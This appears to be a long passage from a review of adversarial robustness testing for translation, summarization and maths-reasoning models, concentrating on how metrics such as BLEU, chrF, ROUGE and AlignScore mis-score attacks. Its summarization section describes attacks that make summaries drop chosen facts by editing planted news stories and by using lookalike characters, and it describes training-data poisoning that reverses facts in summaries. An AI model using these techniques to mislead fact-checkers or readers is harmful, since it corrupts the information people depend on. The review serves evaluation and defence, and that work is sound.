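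The rate of correct refusals should be reported alongside accuracy on answerable questions, because a model that refuses every question would score 100% on refusals. Li and colleagues report both for a way of prompting GPT-3.5 that breaks each problem into small goals and checks them. It raised the score on missing-fact problems from 40.83% to 54.17% and accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 74.17% to 76.67%, so the model was not just refusing more often.

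False documents raise a question that typos don't. Suppose a planted document gives the wrong year for an election. If the user asks when the election took place, the right answer is still the real year. If the user asks what the document reports, it is the false one. An instruction to answer only from the documents makes the second reading more natural, so a benchmark has to specify which one it means before it can count a model's answer as wrong. (Documents can also contain planted instructions, which are a security problem.)

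### Right answers with bad reasons

All of these benchmarks score only the model's final output. Li and colleagues list this among the limitations of GSM-Plus. They did not check the models' solution steps because a reliable measure is hard to design. A model can therefore get full marks by guessing correctly or by making two errors that cancel out. Altering a problem could also make the model's reasoning worse without changing its score.

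*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) gives an idea of how often correct answers in logic come with wrong explanations. It tested GPT-5 on 256 syllogisms, which are short arguments about categories, in four formats. GPT-5 had to decide whether the statements in each syllogism could all be true together and, if they could, draw them as overlapping circles. It made every decision correctly in only one format, where long strings of random symbols replaced the words, and about 10% of its correct decisions in that format came with a wrong explanation. The paper promotes a rival kind of system, and drawing circles may be harder for a model than following the logic, so this figure may not apply to word problems.

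*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tests reasoning steps more directly by giving the model the beginning of a GSM8K solution that already contains a fault, such as a missing step or a claim that the problem's author believes a wrong equation. The model has to finish the solution, which shows whether it recovers from the fault, although the final answer is still a single number.

A program can pass its tests and still be badly written or unsafe. Kumar and Mishra count security as part of robustness in code generation, but ordinary unit tests don't check for it. For example, a function that looks up customers by pasting user input into a database command will pass tests that use ordinary names, but an attacker could type a command instead of a name and delete the records. If a reworded task description led a model to write this version instead of a safe one, the model's ReCode score would not change.

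A model may answer a question about documents correctly from memory, or from a passage that doesn't support the answer. If the system shows its sources, the reader would then get a true statement with a misleading reference. A list of right answers isn't enough to detect this, so a tester has to compare each claim in the answer with the documents, which is a test of faithfulness.

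## Translation and the problem of scoring free text

Translation has been tested adversarially for longer than any other generation task. Because a translation has no label for an attack to flip, the tester has to decide how to measure damage to it and how much counts as a successful attack.

### Typos, forced words and Reddit comments

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added spelling errors to French, German and Czech versions of TED talks and had neural systems translate them into English. Some errors were artificial, such as swapping two letters inside every word of four letters or more. Others were real mistakes taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and these replaced 40% to 51% of the words.

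On German, the popular system Nematus fell from a BLEU score of 34.2 to 3.4 with swapped letters and to 10.7 with the real mistakes. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the real mistakes, and running Google's spell checker first raised the score only to 25.0. Belinkov and Bisk added so many errors that their test is closer to a stress test than to everyday typing, though they did not search for the most harmful errors.

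Training on noisy text helped, but mainly against the same kind of noise. Training on real French mistakes raised the BLEU score of one of Belinkov and Bisk's models from 12.6 to 27.5 on text with such mistakes, but only from 4.3 to 5.3 on text with keyboard typos. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered 20% to 50% of the BLEU points lost to real spelling mistakes. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy comments from Reddit.

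In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) searched for harmful edits instead of adding random ones, using the model's internals to choose and replace a few words of the input. They attacked an English-to-German translation model and a model that condenses a news sentence into a headline. The edits aimed either to change the word at every position in the output or to make the output include one, two or three words chosen in advance.

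| Attacker's goal | Headlines: success | Words changed (of about 30) | Translation: success | Words changed (of about 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen word | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two chosen words | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three chosen words | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

An output can meet the position rule and still mean the same as the original. One of the original headlines was "milosevic orders army back to barracks". Adding "president" to the start would shift every word by one place, so the result would count as completely different.

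The check on the inputs was also weak. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the edits had preserved the meaning because a sentiment classifier's output changed on 2.2% of the 500 news sentences they tested. But a news sentence can change its meaning without changing its sentiment. One edit replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", so that Milosevic "has jean-sebastien most units of his army back to their barracks".

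Cheng and colleagues also concluded that models that write text are more robust than classifiers, because the attacker has to find one particular output among a nearly unlimited number. Their comparison is with image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can change invisibly, so it doesn't show that translation is safer than labelling text. The conclusion also depends on the attacker's goal. Cheng and colleagues left out the easiest goal, changing any word of the output, because their method could achieve it every time.

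The machine translation conference WMT held competitions on robustness in 2019 and 2020. In 2019, teams translated social media text between English and French and between English and Japanese, and the organisers scored the translations with BLEU and human ratings. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) describes the entry that ranked first by BLEU in every language pair. Real comments are more realistic than scrambled letters but, like the ANLI items, they have no clean originals, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from typos.

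### Typos and large language models

Later models handle typos much better. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared OPUS models, which are small and translate one language pair; NLLB, which covers 202 languages; Tower, an open language model with further training for translation; and GPT-3.5, a general chat model. Peters and Martins added one typo to each of 10% to 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a trained metric that takes the source, the translation and a reference as input. They gave COMET the clean source, so the typos could not affect the scoring directly.

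They then fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope estimates how many points a model would lose if every word had a typo. These are the results for English to German:

| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Points lost, swapped letters | Points lost, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 84.6 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 87.8 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.2 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
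| GPT-3.5 | not public | 88.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 |

The clean scores were within four points of each other, yet OPUS lost almost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 when letters were swapped. None of the open models had special training against typos. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS on swapped letters, while a version of NLLB of similar size held up almost as well as the larger version. GPT-3.5 also did worse in some languages, losing 20.9 points on swapped letters when translating from Korean to English.

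The English output of NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as the French source became noisier. NLLB lost about 21 points on that pair, and its fluent output gives a reader who can't read French less warning that the translation is wrong.

Peters and Martins also found that models that handled artificial typos better were better at translating social media text. Correcting the source before translation helped against artificial typos, but it helped the stronger models much less. All the typos were random, so these results don't show how the models would cope with an attacker who searches for the worst ones. GPT-3.5 and Tower are also old models. Zhu and colleagues tested translation too, but they altered only the instruction, so their results don't show how models handle attacks on the source text.

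### Comparing damage to the source and to the translation

Neither BLEU nor COMET can show whether an attack was fair. If someone changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a good system will produce a very different translation, and its score against the old reference will fall. This is the example that Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They propose that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation, and they measure both:

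relative drop = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score, or 0 if the score did not fall

success = source similarity + relative drop

Source similarity measures how close the altered source is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores in the first line compare the translations with a reference, so the relative drop is the performance drop rate, except that it cannot go below zero. The attack succeeds if source similarity and the relative drop add up to more than 1, which means that the translation's score fell by a larger proportion than the source's similarity did.

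Suppose an attack leaves a French sentence 0.9 similar to the original, and the score of the English translation falls from 60 to 45. The relative drop is 15/60 = 0.25. Adding the similarity gives 1.15, which is above the threshold of 1, so the attack succeeds. Another attack leaves the source only 0.6 similar and causes a relative drop of 0.30. The sum is 0.9, so it fails, although it damaged the translation more.

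Any similarity measure can be used to compare the sources and to compare the translations. To choose one, Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, well written) and compared the ratings with three automatic metrics. The metric that best matched the ratings was chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.59 on the French sources and 0.50 on the English translations, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU.

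They then attacked translation models by replacing three words per sentence. One version of the attack could use any word, another only words with similar word vectors, and a third could only swap letters. Here are the averages for French to English on a Transformer, the type of network that modern language models use, on a scale where success means a sum above 100:

| Replacement | Source similarity | Relative drop | Sum |
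|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Similar word | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| Swapped letters | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translations, but it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into a phrase that begins with the French word for "building", which a system can hardly be expected to translate well. Swapping letters did the least damage and was the only attack that succeeded on average.

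Whether an alteration preserves a sentence's meaning also matters for training. When Michel and colleagues trained an older type of model only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on clean French text fell from 55.67 to 53.39. Each altered sentence was still paired with the translation of the original, so the model was learning wrong translations. Training on swapped letters left the clean score at 55.60 and reduced the relative drop under letter-swap attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%.

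The criterion is only as good as its similarity measure. A correlation of 0.59 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the human ratings (0.59² ≈ 0.35). chrF also compares characters, which may favour letter swaps over synonyms. Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, a metric that recognises synonyms. On Czech and German, METEOR rated sources with words replaced by similar ones as closer to the originals than sources with swapped letters. The measure can also miss a change in meaning. In a long sentence, changing "may" to "may not" might leave the source 0.95 similar to the original. If a model translates the new sentence correctly and its score against the old reference falls by 8%, the sum is 0.95 + 0.08 = 1.03, and the correct translation counts as a successful attack.

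The floor at zero adds a smaller bias. If typos change the wording of the translations so that chrF rises by 10% on half the sentences and falls by 10% on the other half, the average change is zero. But the formula counts the rises as zero, which gives an average drop of 5%. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by allowing negative drop rates.

### Other measures and how they fail

A simpler approach is to report the drop against a reference and ignore the source, but this can miss errors. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, their attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The new translation omits the month, but the relative drop is 0.00, probably because the reference, "This is from July, 1969.", also begins with "This is". Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of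 faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, criticise overlap metrics for giving every word equal weight, although a few words carry most of the meaning.

Metrics that compare word vectors can recognise synonyms, but Malin and colleagues note that they may give high scores to sentences that are about the same subject but state different facts. If the reference translation has "July" and the translation being scored has "June", such a metric could rate the two as almost identical.

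Measuring agreement between the clean and attacked outputs requires no reference translation. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports this "prediction stability" alongside BLEU scores against a reference. The measure is useful when nobody has translated the altered sentence, but it counts every difference as an error.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by Narek Maloyan, shows how strict the measure becomes when the two texts have to match exactly. Maloyan made five harmless edits to each of 20 prompts, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation, and sent them to GPT-4o-mini. Only 5% of the edits left the answer unchanged. He didn't measure whether the other answers had become worse, and many of them may have been equally good but worded differently. He also sent each original and edited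 prompt only once, so the experiment has no control for how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

A tester can avoid comparing whole texts by checking for one event, such as whether a forced word appears in the output. A program can check this easily, but the word may be a correct response to the altered source. When Cheng and colleagues tried to force "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a German translation, their program changed the source from "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". A faithful translation of the new source should contain "Hund". Similarly, to force "police arrest" into a headline about food shortages in North Korea, the program put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source.

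Michel and colleagues suggest adapting their criterion to such attacks by also checking that the source doesn't contain the forced word or its translation. This check would catch the dog example but probably not the detectives example, since "detectives" is only related to "police".

### Why the bound for classifiers doesn't carry over

Maloyan's bound for classifiers, V ≤ 1 − R_class, follows from the definition of R_class as the share of inputs on which no allowed edit changes the decision. The theorem assumes that the attacker uses only allowed edits and that the classifier gives no harmful answers on unaltered inputs. Any harmful answer under attack must then be a changed decision, so harmful answers can't be more common than inputs whose decision can change. If the classifier gives harmful answers on 5% of unaltered inputs, the limit rises by 0.05.

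For free text, the thesis compares probabilities instead of decisions. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the model's answer to the original prompt and feeds it back one token at a time, once after the original prompt x and once after the edited prompt x′. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the T tokens of the answer, is

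D_T(x, x′) = (1/T) × sum over steps t of D( p_t(x), p_t(x′) )

Here p_t(x) is the set of probabilities at step t. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. R_stab is 1 minus the largest D_T that any allowed edit can cause, averaged over all prompts.

R_stab changes gradually, so it can stay high even when a single wrong word makes a translation harmful. Suppose an edit to the input makes a model drop "not" from a 100-token translation. If the model's probabilities with and without the edit differ completely at that step and are identical at the other 99, D_T is 0.01 and the score for this input is 0.99. A bound of the same form as the one for classifiers would put the vulnerability at 0.01 or less, although the attack reverses the meaning every time.

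In real use, a model that writes one different word continues from that word, and the rest of the translation may change too. The measure puts back the word from the original answer before the model continues, so it misses any further damage.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of a harmful output can change, but it needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole outputs, and D_T is an average over single tokens along one fixed answer. Even with the right divergence, the limit would be loose for long texts, because the differences add up. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages 0.01 per token over everything the model might write, it reaches 1 over 100 tokens. The inequality then allows the probability of a harmful output to change by up to √(1/2), or about 0.71.

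The thesis's one estimate of R_stab is rough. It averaged 0.115 over the 20 GPT-4o-mini prompts, with values from 0.005 to 0.540. The commercial interface didn't let Maloyan feed back a fixed answer, so he compared answers the model wrote freely. Once two answers differ in wording, their probabilities at the same position belong to different sentences, which probably pushes the score down. He could also see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which he expects to push it up.

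The theorem would apply to translation if a tester treated each complete text as a label, so that any change of wording counted as a changed decision. But the result would be almost useless, because with 5% of answers unchanged, as in the GPT-4o-mini test, the proven upper bound on attack success would be 95% of inputs.

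## Summarization when the source document is altered

Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of its source, so a tester who alters an article has to check both what the summary contains and what it omits. Even if every statement in it is true, the summary can still mislead readers by omitting a fact they needed.

### What an attacker can want

Suppose a newspaper reports that a court convicted a minister of fraud and fined him €2 million, and that he will appeal. Someone who can edit the article before a model summarizes it may have any of these goals:

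| Goal | Summary the attacker wants | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a fact | "The minister appeared in court on Monday" | Whether the conviction is still there |
| Insert a fact | "The court convicted the minister of fraud and bribery" | Whether the article supports every claim |
| Reverse a fact | "The court cleared the minister of fraud" | Whether any claim contradicts the article |
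| Change the emphasis | "The minister will appeal against his fine" | Whether the main news still gets the most space |
| Lower the quality | Garbled or repetitive text | Whether the summary is readable and complete |

An attack succeeds only if the altered article still supports the correct summary. For example, if an attacker deletes every mention of a conviction from an article, a summary that omits the conviction is faithful to the text the model received.

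Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, describe an attacker who plants false stories in several news outlets and edits their wording so that a fact-checking service's summaries omit the false claims. The fact-checkers never see the claims, so they don't debunk them. The attacker has no access to the model's internals but controls part of its input.

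### Why word overlap misses reversed facts

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, and its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words shared with a reference summary. If the reference is "The court convicted the minister of fraud" and the model writes "The court cleared the minister of fraud", the two seven-word sentences share six words, so the false summary scores 6/7, or 0.86. "Judges found the minister guilty of fraud" is correct but shares only four words, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. ROUGE-2 ranks them in the same wrong order, with 0.67 for the false summary and 0.33 for the true one.

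A real summary can also score high on ROUGE after one of its claims is reversed. In a separate experiment, Thota and Nilizadeh left the articles unchanged but replaced some of the example summaries in the training data with versions that reverse their sentiment. Before this change, a model's summary of a report about a London book theft named a 1566 edition of Dante's *Divine Comedy* as the most valuable stolen book. After they replaced 10% of the examples, the model's summary added the word "not" to that statement. The new statement has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97 against the original.

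They counted such reversals with a sentiment classifier, which has a similar weakness. It would probably label both statements about the Dante edition as neutral. BERTScore can also miss reversals because it compares word vectors.

A faithfulness metric has to compare the summary with the source document. QuestEval generates questions and checks whether the summary and the document give matching answers. AlignScore uses a trained model to estimate how well the document supports the summary. Both can make mistakes, but a reversed verdict should at least lower their scores.

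### Changing a few words

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that replaces a few words of the source document. The attack is built around BART, a 2019 text-generating model. It first finds the input word that BART relies on most while writing its summary, skipping the names of people and places. A language model then suggests ten replacements, and the attack removes any antonyms. From the remaining words, it picks the one that it estimates, using BART's internals, will most reduce the probability of the reference summary.

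The attack was tested on two news datasets. Gigaword inputs are about 70 words long, and the attack could change one word in each. CNN/Daily Mail articles average 700 words, and the attack could change 5% of the tokens, or about 35 words.

On Gigaword, the ROUGE-1 score of the strongest earlier model, SSTIA, fell 4.01 points to 36.55, a performance drop rate of about 0.10. On CNN/Daily Mail, R3F lost 7.33 points, averaged over the ROUGE metrics. Both are fine-tuned models that predate the spread of chat models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

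The averages leave out the specific errors in individual summaries. In one article, President Obama asks voters to support "his government's" economic policies. After the program changed "government" to "party", BART wrote that he wanted voters to back the policies of the "gop", the opposing Republican Party. In another article, a single misspelling of "conference" led BART to place a meeting in Greece, although the source said only that it took place "here". Neither version of either article supports these claims, so the edits clearly caused BART to invent them.

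Three doctoral students rated 100 original and 100 altered texts for meaning and grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. For meaning, the altered Gigaword texts scored 4.1 and the originals 4.4, while the altered CNN/Daily Mail texts scored 4.0 and the originals 4.4. These ratings show that the altered texts still made sense, but they are weaker evidence that each one meant the same as its original, because a text can make sense and still report something different.

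Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that had got worse and found that the replacement words were, on average, four times rarer than the words they replaced. Adding attacked articles to the training data, along with other changes to the training method, raised ROUGE-1 under attack from BART's 35.23 to 38.15 on Gigaword. Since the training examples came from the same attack as the test, this result doesn't show how well the model would perform under a different attack.

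### Making a sentence disappear

News articles usually put the most important information first, and summarization models learn to rely on the opening sentences, a tendency called lead bias. Thota and Nilizadeh used it to choose where to attack. They took sets of two or three documents on the same subject and edited the opening sentences of the first document, focusing on distinctive words that also appeared in the model's summary. They then checked how often the edited sentences still appeared in the new summary.

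The table gives the percentage of summaries that contained the opening sentences, for news sets from the Multi-News collection. Lookalikes are words with some letters swapped for characters that look almost the same to a person but are different to a computer, such as a Greek epsilon for an "e".

| Model | No edit | Letter deleted | Synonym | Lookalike word | Sentence paraphrased | Sentence moved to the end | First document moved to the end |
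|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87 | 17 | 36 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 11 |
| T5 | 83 | 21 | 44 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 9 |
| Pegasus | 83 | 24 | 39 | 18 | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 92 | 87 | 37 | 84 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91 | 91 | 90 | 65 | 88 | 35 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 95 | 93 | 89 | 33 | 76 | 16 | 12 |

The first three are older models that the researchers fine-tuned for summarization, and the other three are chat models from 2023 and early 2024. Deleting a letter was very effective against the older models and had almost no effect on the chat models, which fits the pattern for translation. Lookalike characters worked against both groups. In one example, the source reported that the Russian city of Samara had asked residents to shower in pairs to save water for football fans. After the researchers replaced "save" with a lookalike, the summary accurately described the city's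 increased water supply but left out the request to residents.

Moving text did the most damage to the chat models, even though it changes no words. This attack may not always be realistic, because someone who writes one of the articles can rearrange its sentences but usually can't choose where it appears in the set.

The drop for a moved document also does not clearly show that the summary lost information. The articles in a Multi-News set cover the same event, so a model that ignores the opening of one article may take the same fact from another. A test for omission should therefore check the summary for the fact rather than for the particular sentence.

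Thota and Nilizadeh define the measure as 1 if the edited sentences are absent from the summary and 0 if they are present, but their definition includes no rule for recognising a sentence that the model has reworded. Models that summarize in their own words rarely copy whole sentences, so the results depend on how the program matches sentences in the summary to the edited ones. If the program looks for the edited spelling, a model that corrects a typo could count as having left the sentence out.

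In some cases, the same edits lowered ROUGE scores much less. Synonym edits reduced BART's ROUGE-1 score from 0.325 to 0.274, or 16%, but reduced the share of summaries with the opening sentences by 59%. A tester who used only ROUGE would have missed most of the effect the attacker wanted.

### Rewording the important sentences

An edit to a random part of an article may have no effect because the summary doesn't depend on that part. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) therefore used a program to find the article sentence most similar to each sentence of the reference summary. Llama 2 then paraphrased those sentences, and the rest of the article stayed the same. The team doesn't consider this an adversarial attack, since it doesn't search for the wording that worsens a particular model's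 summaries.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and Dolly on CNN/Daily Mail, the one-sentence BBC summaries of XSum, a set of Reddit posts and a smaller news collection. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-2 fell by between 21% and 32%, depending on the model. BERTScore fell by less than 1% for every model except Dolly, for which it fell by 5.8%.

The large ROUGE losses probably come mostly from the method. The program picks the article sentences that share the most distinctive words with the reference and then changes those words. One paraphrase turns "the deadly virus" into "the fatal infection". If the reference contains the first phrase and the model now copies the second, the summary loses ROUGE points without getting worse.

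As a control, Askari and colleagues had Llama 2 paraphrase the same number of sentences from other parts of the article. On 2,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles, the ROUGE-1 score of Llama 2's summaries fell by 1.6%, compared with 7.1% when the important sentences were paraphrased. This confirms that the choice of sentence matters. But the model would also be less likely to copy wording from unimportant sentences, so it is unclear whether the larger drop reflects worse summaries or just different wording.

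The human evaluation gives only weak evidence that paraphrasing the source text lowered the quality of summaries. For eight combinations of model and dataset, student volunteers compared the reference summary with the model's summaries of the original and the paraphrased text. They preferred the reference in four, the summary of the original in three and the summary of the paraphrased text in one. If the model's two summaries were equally good, a split of at least three to one for the original would happen 31% of the time. When GPT-3.5 scored summaries for all 16 combinations, the summaries of paraphrased text came first in four and those of the original in three.

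The same study shows that results for commercial models can be hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score on XSum rose by 16% after paraphrasing. However, the study generated the original summaries in September 2023 and those of the paraphrased documents in December, and OpenAI regularly updates its models. In a smaller rerun with output randomness set to zero, the score fell by 3%. The 16% gain may therefore reflect a change in the model, random variation or both.

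Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) also altered XSum articles in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, as part of a project on writing better instructions for models. Their test set, PertBench, covers classification, sentence simplification and summarization, and uses nine kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms, added words, paraphrases and grammar changes. In long articles, a program edits one randomly chosen sentence at a time. XSum articles average about 19 sentences and their reference summaries have one, so many of the edits probably miss the most important sentence.

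GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-1 score of 14.98 on articles with typos and stray characters when given an instruction that a person wrote, and 21.25 when given one that Shi and colleagues' method produced. They take this as a gain in robustness. However, the comparison includes only altered articles. The new instruction may lead the model to write in the style of the BBC references, which would raise the score on unaltered articles too. Separating the two explanations would require each instruction's score on unaltered articles.

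### Which text counts as correct after the edit

Before scoring a summary, the tester has to decide whether to judge it against the original or the altered document. This problem arises with radiology reports, which typically have a findings section that describes what the scan shows and an impression that gives the conclusions in a sentence or two. Researchers can use the impression as a ready-made reference summary.

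Suppose the findings describe a nodule in the left lung, and the impression recommends a follow-up scan of the left lung. Here are four possible edits:

| Edit | Correct summary afterwards | Can the original impression serve as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a medical term with an exact synonym | Same as before | Yes, though ROUGE may penalise the new term |
| Change "left" to "right" throughout | A nodule in the right lung | No |
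| Change "left" to "right" in the findings only | One that points out the contradiction | No |
| Remove the impression | Same as before | Yes, but the model now has to reach the conclusion itself |

If an edit changes "left" to "right" throughout a radiology report, the model cannot tell from the text that the nodule is on the other side. A summary that repeats "right" is faithful to the document but dangerous for the patient. Scoring it against the original impression would penalize the model for someone else's falsification, while the altered report would count it as correct and test only whether the model copies accurately.

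Changing only the findings makes a better test, because the rest of the report contains evidence of the error. The model should point out the conflict, much as it should point out a missing fact in a mathematics problem. Removing the impression adds nothing false, but it takes away a summary that the model could have copied, so a lower score would mostly show that the task had become harder.

The studies on news and Reddit posts have the same problem. In one Gigaword article, Chen and colleagues' program changed "wildfire" to "bonfire". SSTIA's new summary described winds pushing a "bonfire" towards a ski resort in California. "Bonfire" is faithful to the altered text, but the resort is in Idaho and neither version of the article mentions California. Scoring against the original reference counts both words as errors.

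Some of the other edits also changed facts. One of the Reddit posts that Askari and colleagues paraphrased describes something that happened five years ago and adds that the writer is 18 now. In Llama 2's version, the writer was 18 at the time. The average BERTScore between the original and paraphrased Reddit sentences was 0.92, so average similarity can be high even when some of the pairs disagree. In Thota and Nilizadeh's example of a deleted letter, the surname "Weier" becomes "Weir", which is also a real surname, so a model that copies it has made no mistake.

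A tester can sort the facts in a document by whether the edit changed them. For unchanged facts, the original reference still applies, and any error counts against the model. For changed facts, the tester should check the summary against the altered text or leave those facts out of the score. This takes more work than comparing two summaries, but it prevents a summary that is faithful to the altered text from counting as a failure.

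### How much summaries vary with no attack

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can write different summaries of the same article. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, measured this variation by having small models write 100 summaries of each document with a fixed instruction. The models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with three or four billion parameters. The documents were 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments.

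For one news article, the BERTScore of Llama's 100 summaries ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The team analysed another article in detail, using AlignScore to measure how well the source supported each summary, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Mean AlignScore | Median | Standard deviation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.190 |
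| Llama 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.219 |

Stability is a measure that Bhatnagar and colleagues introduced:

stability = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

Gemma's value of 0.006 means that its best and worst summaries of the same unedited article scored 0.994 apart, almost the whole scale.

The stability measure depends only on the two most extreme summaries, so adding summaries can lower it but never raise it, and a value from 10 summaries isn't comparable with one from 100. It also doesn't measure quality. Llama has the highest stability in the table because its summaries were consistently poor. All three models are small, and larger ones may vary much less. The AlignScore figures come from a single article, and part of their variation may come from AlignScore itself, if it reacts strongly to small differences in wording.

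Still, the variation is large enough that an edit with no effect can look like a successful attack. If a tester makes one Gemma summary before such an edit and one after it, the difference between the two AlignScores has a standard deviation of 0.29 × √2, or about 0.41, so a fall of 0.4 on one article would be unremarkable. Averaging 20 summaries of each version reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09.

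Counting successes article by article can mislead even when there are many articles. Suppose a model includes a certain fact in 90% of its summaries. A tester confirms that one summary includes the fact, edits the article and generates another summary. If the edit does nothing, the second summary will still omit the fact 10% of the time. If the tester tries eight useless edits and counts a success whenever any of the eight summaries omits the fact, the attack success rate will be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

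The solution is to make new summaries of the unaltered article as well, using the same number of attempts:

effect of the attack = failure rate on altered articles − failure rate on new summaries of the originals

If the second rate is also 57%, the attack had no effect. This comparison uses the same idea as Kumar and Mishra's hallucination rate increase, but the normal rate has to come from repeated runs under the same conditions as the attack.

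None of the studies that altered documents reports this comparison, which matters most when effects are small. GPT-3.5 included the opening sentences in 92.7% of Thota and Nilizadeh's unedited sets and in 91.4% to 92.1% of the sets with an added, deleted or swapped letter, a difference that chance could explain. It included them in only 37% of the sets with lookalike words, a drop too large to be random variation.

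Askari and colleagues' finding that models draw on different sentences after paraphrasing is less secure. In their main experiment, the models generated summaries with some randomness, and when a summary had too many sentences, as Llama 2's often did, the researchers kept a random selection of them. Both would change which sentences of the article the summary relied on even if the article stayed the same. The shifts were much smaller when the team reran the experiment without random generation, although they think the rerun's smaller sample may be the reason.

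### Errors that need no attack

The rate of unfaithful summaries is worth measuring even when the source document is unaltered. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two models specialised in Arabic, summarize 100 Arabic texts. Five models then judged whether each summary was accurate. On average, 7.20% of summaries were inaccurate. The study calls this an "attack success rate", but it is an estimate of the ordinary error rate, because nobody altered the texts or tried to mislead the models in the summarization test.

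Limiting summaries to 50 words lowered this average to 5.04%. Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that a length limit makes models more faithful, but in the published table, the whole improvement for the five models in both tests comes from one judge, Llama. Each of the five judges gave these models 500 verdicts per test. Llama's "inaccurate" verdicts fell from 67 to 11, while the other four judges together gave 115 in both tests.

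The judges also disagreed widely about the same summaries. Without the limit, GPT-4o judged 1.2% of them inaccurate, while the Arabic model Jais judged 15.7% inaccurate. (At one point the study gives 15.7% as Jais's own error rate as a summarizer, which was 6.8%.) An attack that raised the rate of inaccurate summaries by five points would matter a great deal, but replacing the judge could change the measured rate by more than that.

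The study did mislead models in a separate question-answering test. Eight models wrote questions about 500 English passages, and two Llama models answered them. Some questions were hard but fair, while others contained a false premise, such as one about the "Mediterranean origins" of the Normans, who came from northern France. The Llama models gave unfaithful answers to 3.4–3.9% of the hard questions and 7.6–7.9% of those with a false premise. The difference of about four percentage points is a better estimate of the false premises' effect than the 7.9% alone.

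On average, 15.4% of answers were unfaithful in Arabic and 5.6% in English. But the tests in the two languages used different texts and partly different models, so the gap may not be due to the language. A similar experiment with summaries would put the false premise in the article, for example as a passing mention of the minister's "earlier conviction", and count how often the summary repeats it. The tester would again have to decide in advance whether repeating it is an error.

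### Long documents and sets of documents

People often use summaries for documents that are too long to read, but the tests use short ones. The longest single documents in the experiments that edit the source are CNN/Daily Mail articles of about 700 words. Bhatnagar and colleagues included medical papers averaging about 3,200 words and court judgments averaging about 4,200, but didn't alter them. Askari and colleagues list long medical and legal documents as a gap in their work.

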